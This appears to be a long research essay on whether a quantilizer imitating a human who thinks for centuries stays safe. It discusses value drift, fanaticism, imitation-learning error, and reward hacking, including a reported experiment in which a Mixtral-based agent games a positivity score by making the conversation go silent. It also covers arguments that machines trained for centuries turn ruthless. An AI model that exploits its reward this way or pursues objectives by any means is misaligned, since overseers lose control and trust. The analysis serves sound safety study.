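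Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it, when it's actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

In a harder example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that reads Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred and that he made up the justification. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. If Fred became that person, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

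This describes well how extra time might make someone safer. It assumes that the harmful plan rests on a mistake or on a feeling the person already disapproves of, that the person would eventually notice this, and that they would then give up the plan. Fred meets all these conditions because he was against hatred from the start. Someone who thought hatred was a fine reason to kill could go through the same process and keep the plan.

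In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) defined an AI's goal as whatever a particular person would settle on after thinking for an extremely long time in favourable surroundings, with a powerful computer to help. The AI wouldn't have to carry out the whole deliberation, because it could reason about the likely result, much as people can predict some of a wise friend's advice.

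Christiano doesn't consider this an adequate solution. He says only that it was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. One of the drawbacks he later listed is that it depends on the decisions of hypothetical humans very unlike real ones.

The person in Christiano's proposal delivers one verdict about what is worth aiming at, and can revise it for as long as they like first. The slowed-down human whose actions a quantilizer copies keeps choosing actions, some of which may be irreversible, and may choose them at any stage of their thinking. They might act in the year 400 on a terrible idea that they would have recovered from by the year 600.

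### Company and comfort

Centuries of thought might also drive a person mad. Prisoners who spend months in solitary confinement often report anxiety, paranoia and hallucinations, although they are there against their will and many were unwell beforehand. Yudkowsky says an extrapolation shouldn't show who someone would become if they made decisions alone in a padded cell, partly because other people help make us nice. Dai likewise imagines people in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with others for company.

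Company would probably prevent the worst effects of isolation, but the discussions in Colorado showed that it can also strengthen whatever a group already believes. People in a comfortable environment may also be poor judges of situations they have never been in. One researcher said he would often trust real people in a difficult situation more than idealized people reasoning about it from afar. Christiano answered that the idealized people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement. They could, but they might avoid unpleasant experiences, such as being tortured, even if these could teach them a lot about whether torture is ever acceptable.

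Vladimir Slepnev, another participant in these debates, has pointed out that an idealized human might also conclude that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. Someone who gets a thousand years to think about each decision, while no time passes outside, would not find this hard to guess. If they stopped believing that the people outside were real, they would lose one of the main reasons not to hurt them.

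### Whether thoughtful people would agree

If everyone ended up with much the same decent values after enough thought, it would hardly matter which person a designer chose to imitate. The one person in a thousand who is dangerous in the earlier model would gradually come to agree with everyone else.

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought in 2025, think it unlikely that most people would come to hold the correct moral view and be moved to act on it, even in a rich and technologically advanced society. If morality depends on what each person cares about, people who start with different concerns have little reason to reach the same view. If there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's concerns, people might discover it and not care much about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse see more hope in trade and compromise between people who want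 different things, but these aren't available to someone thinking alone.

Disagreement doesn't make people dangerous. A thousand people could reflect for a thousand years, reach a thousand different views about art, family and the good life, and all still refuse to kill. A quantilizer requires agreement on a short list of things never to do, which is much easier to reach than agreement on what is best.

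### Seven versions of one man

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has doubts about his own extrapolated wishes. In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), he imagines a series of seven versions of himself, each of whom reshapes the next. The original wants to be more altruistic. His successors extend their concern to all sentient creatures, then to all living things because sentience is hard to define, then to everything worthwhile because life is hard to define too, and finally to everything. The seventh is upset that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve what remains.

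No real person would follow this exact path, and the reasoning is poor at several points. One reader noted that "all worthwhile things" just means all valuable things, which is circular, and that each version should be clever enough to catch such errors. The same reader thought that each version should have to persuade the one before it. But each version already approves of the next, so this requirement wouldn't stop the series if every step looked small.

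A different reader considered showing the original Armstrong where a change would eventually lead and letting him refuse it. The original would certainly reject the seventh Armstrong, but a committed racist would also reject a later self who had learned more and stopped being racist. As a compromise, the reader suggested letting people move two or three steps from where they started, which leaves some room to grow but not enough to end up somewhere horrifying.

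Others thought Armstrong was unfair to the later versions. One pictured an eighteenth-century man refusing to give rights to black people because the next step would be rights for women. Another compared the worry to children who notice that adults care more about work than play and set out to solve "the problem of growing up".

In reply, Yudkowsky imagined presenting the series to an AI as an example of how extrapolation shouldn't work. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. In another reader's version, the human admits to not being smart enough to answer and asks the AI for more intelligence. The AI then asks for a rule to determine which upgrades are safe.

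No rule in that discussion stops every bad change and allows every good one, but a designer worried about catastrophe doesn't need such a rule. If the original person can veto irreversible actions but not beliefs, the racist's later self can still stop being racist, and the seventh Armstrong can still pity the rocks. The veto would delay some good, drastic reforms, which is a real drawback, but people can usually carry out a good reform later.

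Armstrong also suggested counting the different endpoints of the process. If ten trillion moral starting points led to only a thousand endpoints, he would conclude that the process was flawed. A reader objected that most searches for a best answer end in far fewer places than they could start from. I think both have a point only if the number of endpoints is taken as evidence of how strongly the process shapes people, because it isn't evidence of whether the endpoints are good.

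### Value drift

The versions of Armstrong are an extreme case of value drift. Someone who learns that fish feel pain and stops eating them may be applying an old concern to a new fact, which is not drift. The same person has drifted if they gradually stop caring about pain at all and their earlier self would have been appalled. It is hard for people to tell which has happened to them, because someone who has drifted will probably describe the change as learning.

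*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, also by Armstrong, gives a reason to expect drift to be harmful. A person who is trying to make their values consistent stops when they no longer feel any need to change them. They judge whether they have finished only by the values they hold at that point, so nothing guarantees that those values resemble the ones they started with.

Mistakes can also end the reflection too early. Suppose somebody cares about both preserving cultures and protecting individual freedom, which often conflict. Balancing the two is hard, and dropping one would be simpler. But once they have dropped a value completely, they no longer have any reason to bring it back.

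Suppose, for illustration, that a person has ten basic values and a 1% chance of permanently losing each one in any decade. After a thousand years, each value has a 37% chance of surviving, and the chance that all ten survive is about one in 23,000. If a lost value instead had a 10% chance of returning each decade, each would be present about 91% of the time, however long the person went on thinking. The long-run result therefore depends on whether lost values come back, which seems more likely if other people still hold them and can object to their loss.

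In the discussion of that post, a reader described how a person might go wrong without making any single change they regretted. The person improves their life a little with fame, company or drugs, then improves it again, and eventually notices that they would rather have the life they began with. Comparing each step only with the one before it would never reveal this. Another reader proposed that a person's morality should be allowed to become more consistent only if it didn't also become simpler, so that it grew like a body of law. This would at least stop the person from dropping one of two conflicting values just to make the problem easier.

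Information also affects drift. As one of Armstrong's readers pointed out, a hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about other people, and a hundred stories of cruelty might make them care less. Nobody can take in every story at once, so the order matters. In a sealed room, the order depends on what the person happens to think of next.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Some arguments reach extreme conclusions from premises that look mild. In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than any modest guaranteed benefit.

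Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain. You might reasonably prefer a 90% chance of saving 2,000. If so, you might also prefer an 81% chance of saving 4,000, and so on, each time cutting the chance by a tenth and doubling the number of people. After 197 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, the last gamble is better than saving 1,000 people for certain.

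Hardly anyone believes that conclusion, but it is hard to say which trade was the mistake. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of avoiding the conclusion has a drawback. You can refuse some trade, but then you turn down a slightly riskier option no matter how enormous its prize is. Or you can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, which makes it hard to choose consistently among several options. A person with a thousand years to think may feel obliged to solve this problem, which a person in a hurry never has to face, and might become a fanatic by accepting the conclusion.

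A fanatic could then justify almost anything. Suppose somebody thinks a war that would kill a million people has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^18 future lives. By that estimate, the war saves a billion lives on average, a thousand times the number it kills.

The best reply is that nobody could know that the chance is one in a billion. The war might also cause the loss it was supposed to prevent, and if the chance of that is two in a billion, the war is a disaster by the same calculation. A careful person would see that the answer depends on numbers they made up. But someone who has spent a century thinking of reasons for the war may have thought of very few against it, as the experiments on mere thought would suggest, and then the numbers will look one-sided to that person.

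A person could also limit how much any outcome can count, ignore probabilities below some threshold, or refuse to kill innocent people even when the calculation favors it. Each of these rules is somewhat arbitrary, which is a weakness in a philosophical theory. If this report were meant to advise designers, I would say the arbitrariness is well worth accepting in a person whose actions a machine will copy, and most designers would surely agree.

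### From not harming to an empty world

Antinatalists believe that it is wrong to have children. One argument for this begins with a duty that nearly everyone accepts.

1. It is wrong to inflict serious harm on someone who hasn't agreed to it, except to spare them something worse.
2. Everyone who is born suffers serious harm at some point, and then dies.
3. Nobody agrees to be born, and somebody who is never born has nothing to be spared from.
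4. Therefore it is wrong to have children.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives an example that supports the opening premise. A rich man wants to share his wealth with people he can't contact, so he drops gold bars on them from a plane. One bar breaks a man's arm, though he ends up much richer. Most people feel that the rich man has wronged him, even if he is glad to have the gold. Shiffrin doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong, but the philosopher David Benatar does, and he accepts that humanity should therefore die out.

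One can reply that parents aren't like the man in the plane, because a child has no life to interfere with before it exists. One can also reply that a duty about how to treat existing people was never meant to cover creating new ones. Philosophers still dispute these replies, and an imitated person could accept or reject them.

Benatar's belief is extremely radical, but acting on it would be quite harmless because he wants people to choose not to have children and doesn't want anyone killed. An antinatalist who released a virus to sterilise everyone would violate the argument's opening premise by seriously harming billions of people without their agreement.

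To get from the belief to the virus, a person has to replace the duty not to cause harm with the aim of reducing total harm. These sound similar, and someone who thinks about harm for centuries might slip from one to the other without noticing. Philosophers have long objected to the view that only suffering matters, because it seems to imply that you should painlessly destroy the world if you could.

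Demanding consistency doesn't protect people from conclusions like these. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that every theory of how to value populations must violate at least one highly intuitive condition. Someone who insists on a complete and consistent theory will therefore have to give up something that seemed obvious, which most people avoid by never working out a theory.

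### Believing and acting

Many academic philosophers have alarming opinions but live ordinary lives. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that about 60% of ethicists thought regularly eating meat from mammals was bad, compared with about 19% of professors outside philosophy. But the ethicists weren't clearly less likely to say they had eaten some at their last evening meal.

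A quantilizer copies actions, so this gap between belief and action could make it much safer. Suppose a thousand years of thought gives someone a 10% chance of coming to believe in a catastrophic plan, but people with that belief act on it in only one choice in 100,000. The overall rate is then one in a million. If long thought also makes people take their beliefs more seriously, so that those who believe in the plan act on it in one choice in 100, the rate rises to one in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to one in ten.

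Goetz (2009) argues in *Reason as memetic immune disorder* that reasoning makes people take their beliefs more seriously, and that this is dangerous. In his view, every culture contains some dangerous ideas, along with blind spots that stop people from acting on them. People who grow up in a religion learn which of its commands they can ignore. Adult converts haven't learned this, and some try to follow every command in their scriptures. Goetz remembers missionaries telling stories about new converts who insisted on following Old Testament commandments, and everyone laughing a little at the converts' naivety.

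*Buckets and memetic immune disorders* restates his argument in terms of logic. Suppose you believe some claim P, which is false but does no harm because you never apply it to anything. Careful, valid reasoning then convinces you that P implies Q. You now have to believe Q as well, and Q may imply that you should do something terrible, in which case you would have been safer without the reasoning.

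The example of converts is weaker than it looks because, as one of Goetz's readers noted, people who change religion as adults have chosen to do so and probably had more zeal to begin with. In another of Goetz's examples, Americans long believed that all people are equal, but blind spots stopped them from freeing slaves or letting women vote. Taking that belief seriously was one of the best things Americans did, so this example supports the opposite conclusion.

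Closing the gap between belief and action makes a person more radical, but whether it makes them more dangerous depends on the beliefs. Goetz recommends being careful when you depart from everyone around you, although he thinks most people are already too careful about this. He also recommends paying attention when a conclusion repels you. Both would be harder for a slowed-down human, who may have nobody around to depart from and whose revulsion may have faded long ago.

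### Short sessions and many copies

A designer could avoid most of these problems by never letting anyone think for very long. Many copies of the same person could each work for an hour, starting fresh every time, and pass their results on, instead of one person thinking for a thousand years. One participant in an online discussion of Christiano's proposals sketched an argument that this would prevent value drift.

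1. Ordinary questions are very unlikely to change anybody's values within an hour.
2. Someone who splits a harmless question into smaller ones won't turn it into a harmful one, unless their values have already changed.
3. Having several copies vote on each result removes rare accidents.
4. Therefore no copy ever receives a question that changes its values, however long the whole process runs.

The participant admitted that the argument was sloppy. It is most convincing for problems such as proving a theorem or finding a move in Go, where it's hard to see how the material could corrupt anyone.

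Dai objected that the copies have to share information to do work that would take one person years. One copy might pass a persuasive but wrong philosophical insight on to the rest. A thousand years of thought takes about 8.8 million one-hour sessions. If one session in a million produces such an insight, and every later copy accepts it, the process will almost certainly go wrong.

Voting helps if such insights are accidents. If three copies work separately on each step, and pass on a bad insight only when at least two of them have it, the chance of failure over the thousand years falls to at most about one in 38,000. But Dai's deeper worry was that the person might be prone to certain mistaken arguments. If a bad argument convinces 60% of the copies who think of it, a majority vote among 101 such copies would approve it about 98% of the time, which is worse than relying on one copy.

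Requiring everyone to agree works much better against a tendency like that. The chance that 20 copies all accept an argument that convinces 60% of copies is about one in 27,000, if they judge it separately. But a single stubborn copy can also block a good plan, so it makes sense to require unanimity only for drastic or irreversible actions. Unanimity also fails to protect against an argument that eventually convinces every copy. In a related discussion, one researcher noted that images designed to fool one image-recognition program tend to fool others too, and copies of one person are far more alike than those programs are.

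### Stopping and handing back

Yudkowsky wanted his AI to be slow to accept a "yes" from people's extrapolated selves and quick to listen to a "no". His example is a distant future self who will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That's a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake now, but it might be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecake we have. He also wanted an instruction to count for less the greater its distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today.

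A designer could treat a slowed-down human in the same way. After 900 years of thought, the human's warning would be enough to stop an action, but their proposal would need the agreement of the person as they were at the start. This would keep many of the benefits of long thought, because the original person can check a proof or test a drug without having thought for 900 years. A proposal to reorganise society on principles that only the later person understands would not get that agreement.

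One of Armstrong's readers suggested letting a person's earlier and later selves argue out their disagreements. Another asked how anyone would distinguish a good argument from hypnosis, brainwashing or clever manipulation. Someone with 900 years of practice and a perfect knowledge of their audience might be able to talk their younger self into anything. Written proposals and outside reviewers would reduce that risk but couldn't remove it.

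If people's wishes turn out to be too contradictory or unpredictable to extrapolate, Yudkowsky's AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way rather than guessing. An imitated human should have similar options, such as doing nothing or handing the decision back to the people who asked. Stopping is usually easier to recover from than a drastic plan, though it isn't always safe.

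The option to hand a decision back would mostly attract people with doubts. A person who has become certain that the world needs a war has no reason to use it, so a designer worried about certainty has to set the time limit in advance. A limit of one week per decision would rule out anything that takes a century to discover, good or bad, but would still leave as much time as the handgun waiting periods that seemed to work best.

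## What a machine imitator predicts for a human nobody has observed

A quantilizer relies on a machine's prediction of what a human with more time to think would do, without consulting that human. Its base distribution therefore contains the machine's mistakes as well as the human's own bad choices.

Those mistakes can easily be a larger risk than the person's own choices. Suppose the person would choose a catastrophic action one time in a million. The machine imitates them correctly 99.9% of the time, and one in a hundred of its mistakes is catastrophic. The mistakes add a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the person's own. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, they raise the maximum chance of catastrophe from one in 10,000 to about one in 900.

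A designer could ask a model what the person would do after a thousand years of thought. No training data show anyone thinking for that long, so the model would have to extrapolate from people who thought for hours or years, and perhaps from fiction about immortals. The designer could instead have the model imitate the person's thinking one step at a time, with each step building on the ones before. Each step might look ordinary, but an early mistake could lead the imitation into situations that the person's records don't cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

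*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that the limit on an imitator's error grows with the square of the number of steps. Going from ten steps to a thousand raises that limit 10,000-fold. If mistakes are easy to recover from, better training can make the limit grow only in proportion to the number of steps. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some tasks with smoothly varying actions, such as steering, an imitator's error when it acts can be exponentially larger than its error in training. Many imitators do far better than these worst cases, but imitating a thousand years of thought would take a great many steps, so the error could still grow large.

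### Why more data may not be enough

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that collecting more human data would solve this problem. The paper studies an idealized Bayesian imitator, which predicts a person's actions by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that might describe how the person behaves. Shorter programs start with more weight, and weight then shifts towards the programs that best predict the person's actions.

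Their main theorem depends on a simple construction.

1. Take any program that predicts the person well.
2. Write a second program that copies it until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever scores nearly the best on the machine's task.
3. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no data can favour one over the other.
4. The second program is longer, so it starts with less weight. If it needs Δ extra bits, it has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

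The imitator must therefore assign the switch a probability of at least roughly 2^−Δ, however decent the person is. If Δ, the length of the extra instructions, were only 20 bits, this minimum would be about one in a million, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it to one in 10,000. The real length is unknown and could be much larger, but it is small when both the event and the machine's goal are simple to describe.

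For the slowed-down human, one such event is "this person has now been thinking for 200 years," which is short to describe and has never been true of anyone. Any data we can collect could be identical for someone who would stay decent forever and someone who would stay decent for 199 years and then do something monstrous.

More data would rule out switches at events that have already happened, but there would always be new events. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event of your second month of life with the simplest one of last month. The recent one takes longer to describe, but they prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

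### Close to the imitator, far from the person

AI companies often refine a language model by rewarding it for good answers while limiting how far it can move from a model that imitates human text. Cohen and colleagues asked whether such a limit keeps a machine safe. They measured the distance with KL divergence, which we also used to analyze picking the best of n plans. A quantilizer also obeys such a limit, because its KL divergence from its base distribution is at most log(1/q), or about 4.6 when q = 0.01.

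A machine can be close to the imitator but very far from the person. Suppose the person would never take some action, and the imitator gives it a chance of one in a thousand. By the usual training measure, the imitator's error is only about 0.001, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take the action one time in ten.

This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument from precedent that an advanced imitator is probably safe. Strange behaviour stays rare when a machine only samples from the imitator. The danger comes from adding a step that selects high-scoring behaviour, as a quantilizer does.

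Cohen and colleagues tested part of the theory on the language model Mixtral. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original model wrote the student's. Another program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reliable 0.5. The agent switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10, it moved towards the same silence but couldn't fully achieve it. Most of the budget the agent used went on the first few replies, because once a conversation has gone quiet, the original model also predicts that it will stay quiet.

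Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original teacher above the budget-20 agent 89% of the time and above the budget-10 agent 85% of the time. A budget of 10 allows the agent to settle on behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the imitator's probability for this behaviour was probably too high.

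The experiment is a good demonstration that a machine can exploit an imitator's open-mindedness, but Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the experiment didn't test the claim that the highest-scoring behaviour is usually simple. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has less than half of the smaller budget, so it might not have fallen silent. The quantilizer would be more exposed if the imitator were worse at predicting the person, as it surely would be for someone who had been thinking for over 800 years.

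### An imitator that asks

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already designed an imitator that avoids this problem by underestimating the probability of each action. It keeps a shortlist of plausible theories about the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory on the list gives it. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks the person what to do. Here is an invented example with three theories.

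| Action | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Negotiate | 35% | 48% | 30% | 30% |
| Seize the power grid | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask the person | – | – | – | 20% |

If the true theory is on the shortlist, the imitator can never make an action more likely than the person would. A quantilizer that drew on this imitator, and treated asking a question as one of the available actions, would recover the original guarantee that each action is at most 1/q times as likely as it is for the real person. The designer can make the true theory very likely to stay on the shortlist by keeping the list long, but the imitator will then ask more questions.

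The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. In a toy example from the 2022 paper, the person is a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million theories of how she chooses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked her for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a restaurant at roughly three-eighths of the steps, so she handled about 4% of the requests.

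When an imitator's theories make different predictions about an ordinary person, it can ask her what she would do, but it can't ask someone who has thought for 900 years, because no such person exists. The designer could send the question to the ordinary person instead, but then the machine would partly be imitating someone who has had much less time to think. This would probably happen most often on the decisions for which the designer wanted the extra thought.

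Even so, a machine that stops when it can't tell what the person would do is much safer than one that guesses, but it is hard to build. The ideal version needs far too much computing, and Cohen and colleagues say nobody knows how to approximate it well. Several separately trained models could stand in for the shortlist, but they might share a blind spot, and the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit the machine's capabilities.

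### Language models that reason before they share

Nobody can observe the slowed-down human, but researchers can study a language model instead. They can easily give the model more reasoning and run it thousands of times. They have done this with many of the games and dilemmas that psychologists use on people.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models from four companies with versions that reason before answering. They ran each model 100 times on each game. The table covers the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give away.

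| Model, without → with reasoning | Average share given away | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

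Reasoning reduced cooperation in every row, and it also lowered the earnings of the models that reasoned. In a repeated public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 players earned 740.

But the size of the drop varies widely. GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so the first row can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The last row compares one model with itself, and its cooperation fell by only four to six points in the two games with a yes-or-no choice.

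Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps, and its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% with no added steps to 33% with 15. But GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that follows that instruction will become more selfish. As in the human experiments on punishment, the topic of the reasoning may matter more than its length.

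The drop looks like the old finding that people become less generous when they stop to think, but the large replication did not reproduce that finding. The models may therefore show a famous human effect much more strongly than people do. Li and Shirado warn that AI need not follow human patterns, and in their results on punishing other players, the direction of the effect varied by model.

### Reasoning about gambles and lives

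*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave the same choices between gambles to 20 models and 360 people. Among the leading models, those built for reasoning closely followed the rule of always taking the higher average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation for people was only 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from that rule. Ordinary conversational models were a little more like people, but the closest reached a correlation of only 0.42.

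The reasoning models' results faintly resemble those of the human experiments, in which a short wait moved people's valuations of a coin flip slightly towards its average payoff. The models' valuations nearly matched that average. By comparing related open models, Ge and colleagues traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. A person who takes longer over a bet gets no such training, so the models' behaviour is poor evidence of how extra time would affect that person.

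Other studies differ on which way models err. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had two models play real survey respondents, and both were more risk-averse than the people they played. The reasoning model, o1-mini, came closer to the real answers than GPT-4o did, the reverse of what Ge and colleagues found. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), some models avoided risk more than people did and others strongly sought it, so a designer's choice of model could determine whether the imagined person seemed timid or reckless.

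*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in some models and gave them prompts meant to induce anger or fear. Without reasoning, many of them chose with little regard for which gamble paid more on average. The fear prompts often made the models extremely averse to risk, and one almost never gambled in some settings.

On moral dilemmas, longer reasoning hasn't pushed models in one direction either. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examined an earlier finding that reasoning makes models more willing to turn a trolley so that it kills fewer people. GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason at length, said yes every time to the original question. GPT-4o was undecided on that wording but said yes almost every time to two others. The reasoning models said yes whatever the wording, so reasoning had made the answers more consistent without making them more utilitarian.

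*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) varied how much reasoning effort models put into 285 dilemmas in which protecting a particular subject can conflict with preventing the worse physical outcome. With more effort, several models put the subject first less often. But one model put the subject first slightly more often at a low setting than with reasoning off, another did so more often at the top setting than at the one below, and a third hardly changed. Group discussion had a clearer effect. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models that discussed dilemmas in groups were more willing to approve of harming one person to help many than models that judged alone.

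### Telling a model that it is in a hurry

A prompt that asks a model to imitate someone with a thousand years to think describes extra time without giving the model any. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) tested both describing extra time and giving it, using questions about whether somebody had broken a rule. For example, a blind man who takes a guide dog into a restaurant breaks the wording of a "no dogs" rule but not its purpose, while a man who brings a noisy pet monkey does the opposite. In an earlier experiment, people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the wording, and less on the purpose, than people who had four seconds to answer.

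The researchers told models about the same time limits but had them answer with a single number, so the models did the same amount of computing either way. The instruction did not change the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Gemini Pro 1.5 partly matched people. When someone had broken only the wording of a rule, it classified this as a violation 54% of the time when told to hurry and 70% when told to reflect. Claude 3 Opus shifted similarly on wording but gave the rule's purpose more weight when told to reflect, whereas people give it less.

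Newer models were just as divided. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash followed the human pattern, while Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini gave purpose more weight after the delay. These effects also appeared or disappeared depending on the wording of the general instructions.

Then the researchers dropped the time limits and varied how much five other models actually reasoned. This made no significant difference for three of them. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort, and Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the wording as its effort increased, whereas people who waited relied on it more. So a model may imitate a stereotype of a person with more time, or may itself reason for longer, but neither reliably predicts what the person would do.

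Stereotypes may also exaggerate. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) gave 14 models stories based on illusions about time, such as the feeling that an emotional moment lasts longer. The models showed every effect that people did, in the same direction but generally more strongly. A model portraying someone after a thousand years of thinking might produce a caricature, either serenely wise or completely inhuman, depending on which stories it had learned from.

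In the study of rules, the models' answers also varied less than people's. On a seven-point scale, the typical standard deviation was 1.16 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the first four models, even after the researchers had adjusted the settings to bring the spreads closer. If an imitator leaves out the rare person who reasons their way to something terrible, a quantilizer that draws on it becomes safer, but anyone who uses the imitator to study how dangerous long thought is will underestimate the danger.

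### Models trained on human choices

A model trained on psychology experiments might be a better stand-in for a person. The best-known example is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on Psych-101, a large collection of human choices. Centaur predicts a person's next choice well. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trains smaller models on the same data.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person over time. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) had Centaur make its own choices throughout whole experiments. In one, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have many choices left than when they have few. Centaur had trained on this task and predicted people's individual choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it chose for itself, the number of choices left had little effect on how much it explored. This matters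 a great deal for imitating a slowed-down human, because the imitation would have to build on its own earlier choices for centuries.

The nearest thing to a test of Centaur on thinking time compares its uncertainty with how long people took to choose. Centaur is less certain about the choices that people make slowly, and its creators counted this as a match with human behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that people are generally slower when a choice is uncertain, so any model that predicts their choices accurately will show the same correlation. The correlation is not evidence that Centaur would correctly predict how people's choices would change if they had more time.

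Models can also make choices similar to people's through a different process. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models learned about gambles from experience, and their overall choices looked similar to people's. But the models reacted too strongly to the latest results, which people don't do in the same way. Because of such differences, a model that matches people over a hundred choices can easily diverge from them over a million.

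### Centuries in a sealed box

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that imitation can last that long. He thinks language models can imitate a person as they are today, or the same person after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he thinks the models are bad at imitating how the person changes during that month, at least in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has invented yet.

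In a discussion of his post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People then open it, hoping to find new sciences, as they would if a human civilisation had been inside.

1. The models can't hold centuries of new knowledge as notes alone, so something has to keep updating their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
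2. Something also has to decide which new ideas to keep. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, errors build up until the whole system goes wrong.
3. The choice must therefore depend on results, meaning how well an idea serves some objective.
4. Century after century, training on that objective dilutes what the models learned from people, until hardly any of it is left.

If the process replaced a tenth of the remaining human influence each century, about 35% would be left after a thousand years and 0.5% after five thousand. The resulting system would pursue its objective by any available means, which is why Byrnes expects it to be ruthless. This resembles value drift in a person, but a machine's drift comes from its training objective and may not match any change a human could undergo.

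One reader objected that designers could keep training the model's character so that the human share never fell towards zero. The reader added that the model could check new ideas against its existing values, much as people interpret their experiences in light of what they care about. The reader thought this would more likely than not produce decent AIs, but was less confident about machines far beyond human ability.

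Byrnes replied that character training works because a model has learned from human text what words like "honest" mean. If everyone on the internet who promised to be honest had then lied, training a model to promise honesty would teach it to lie. The further a model moves from human text, the less reason there is to expect such training to work. This is a serious difficulty, but it concerns a system nobody has built, and Byrnes thinks language models could never populate the box.

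Another objection, which bears more directly on the slowed-down human, is that people have social instincts and still invent things, so a machine that faithfully imitated how people learn would not become ruthless in the box unless people did. On this view, the problem Byrnes describes comes from failing to imitate people rather than from imitation itself. The objection seems right in principle, but the designer would still need an imitator that copies how a person changes over centuries, and the only examples to learn from cover a few decades.

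A model whose weights never change, so that nothing can dilute them, might get round this by writing down what it discovers for its later self to read. Byrnes thinks this fails for deep new subjects. He imagines a series of capable adults from before the invention of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, who each work for an hour and leave notes for the next. Each would need far more than an hour just to understand the notes, so the work would stall. If he's right, using many short sessions would protect a person's values but severely limit what the person could discover.

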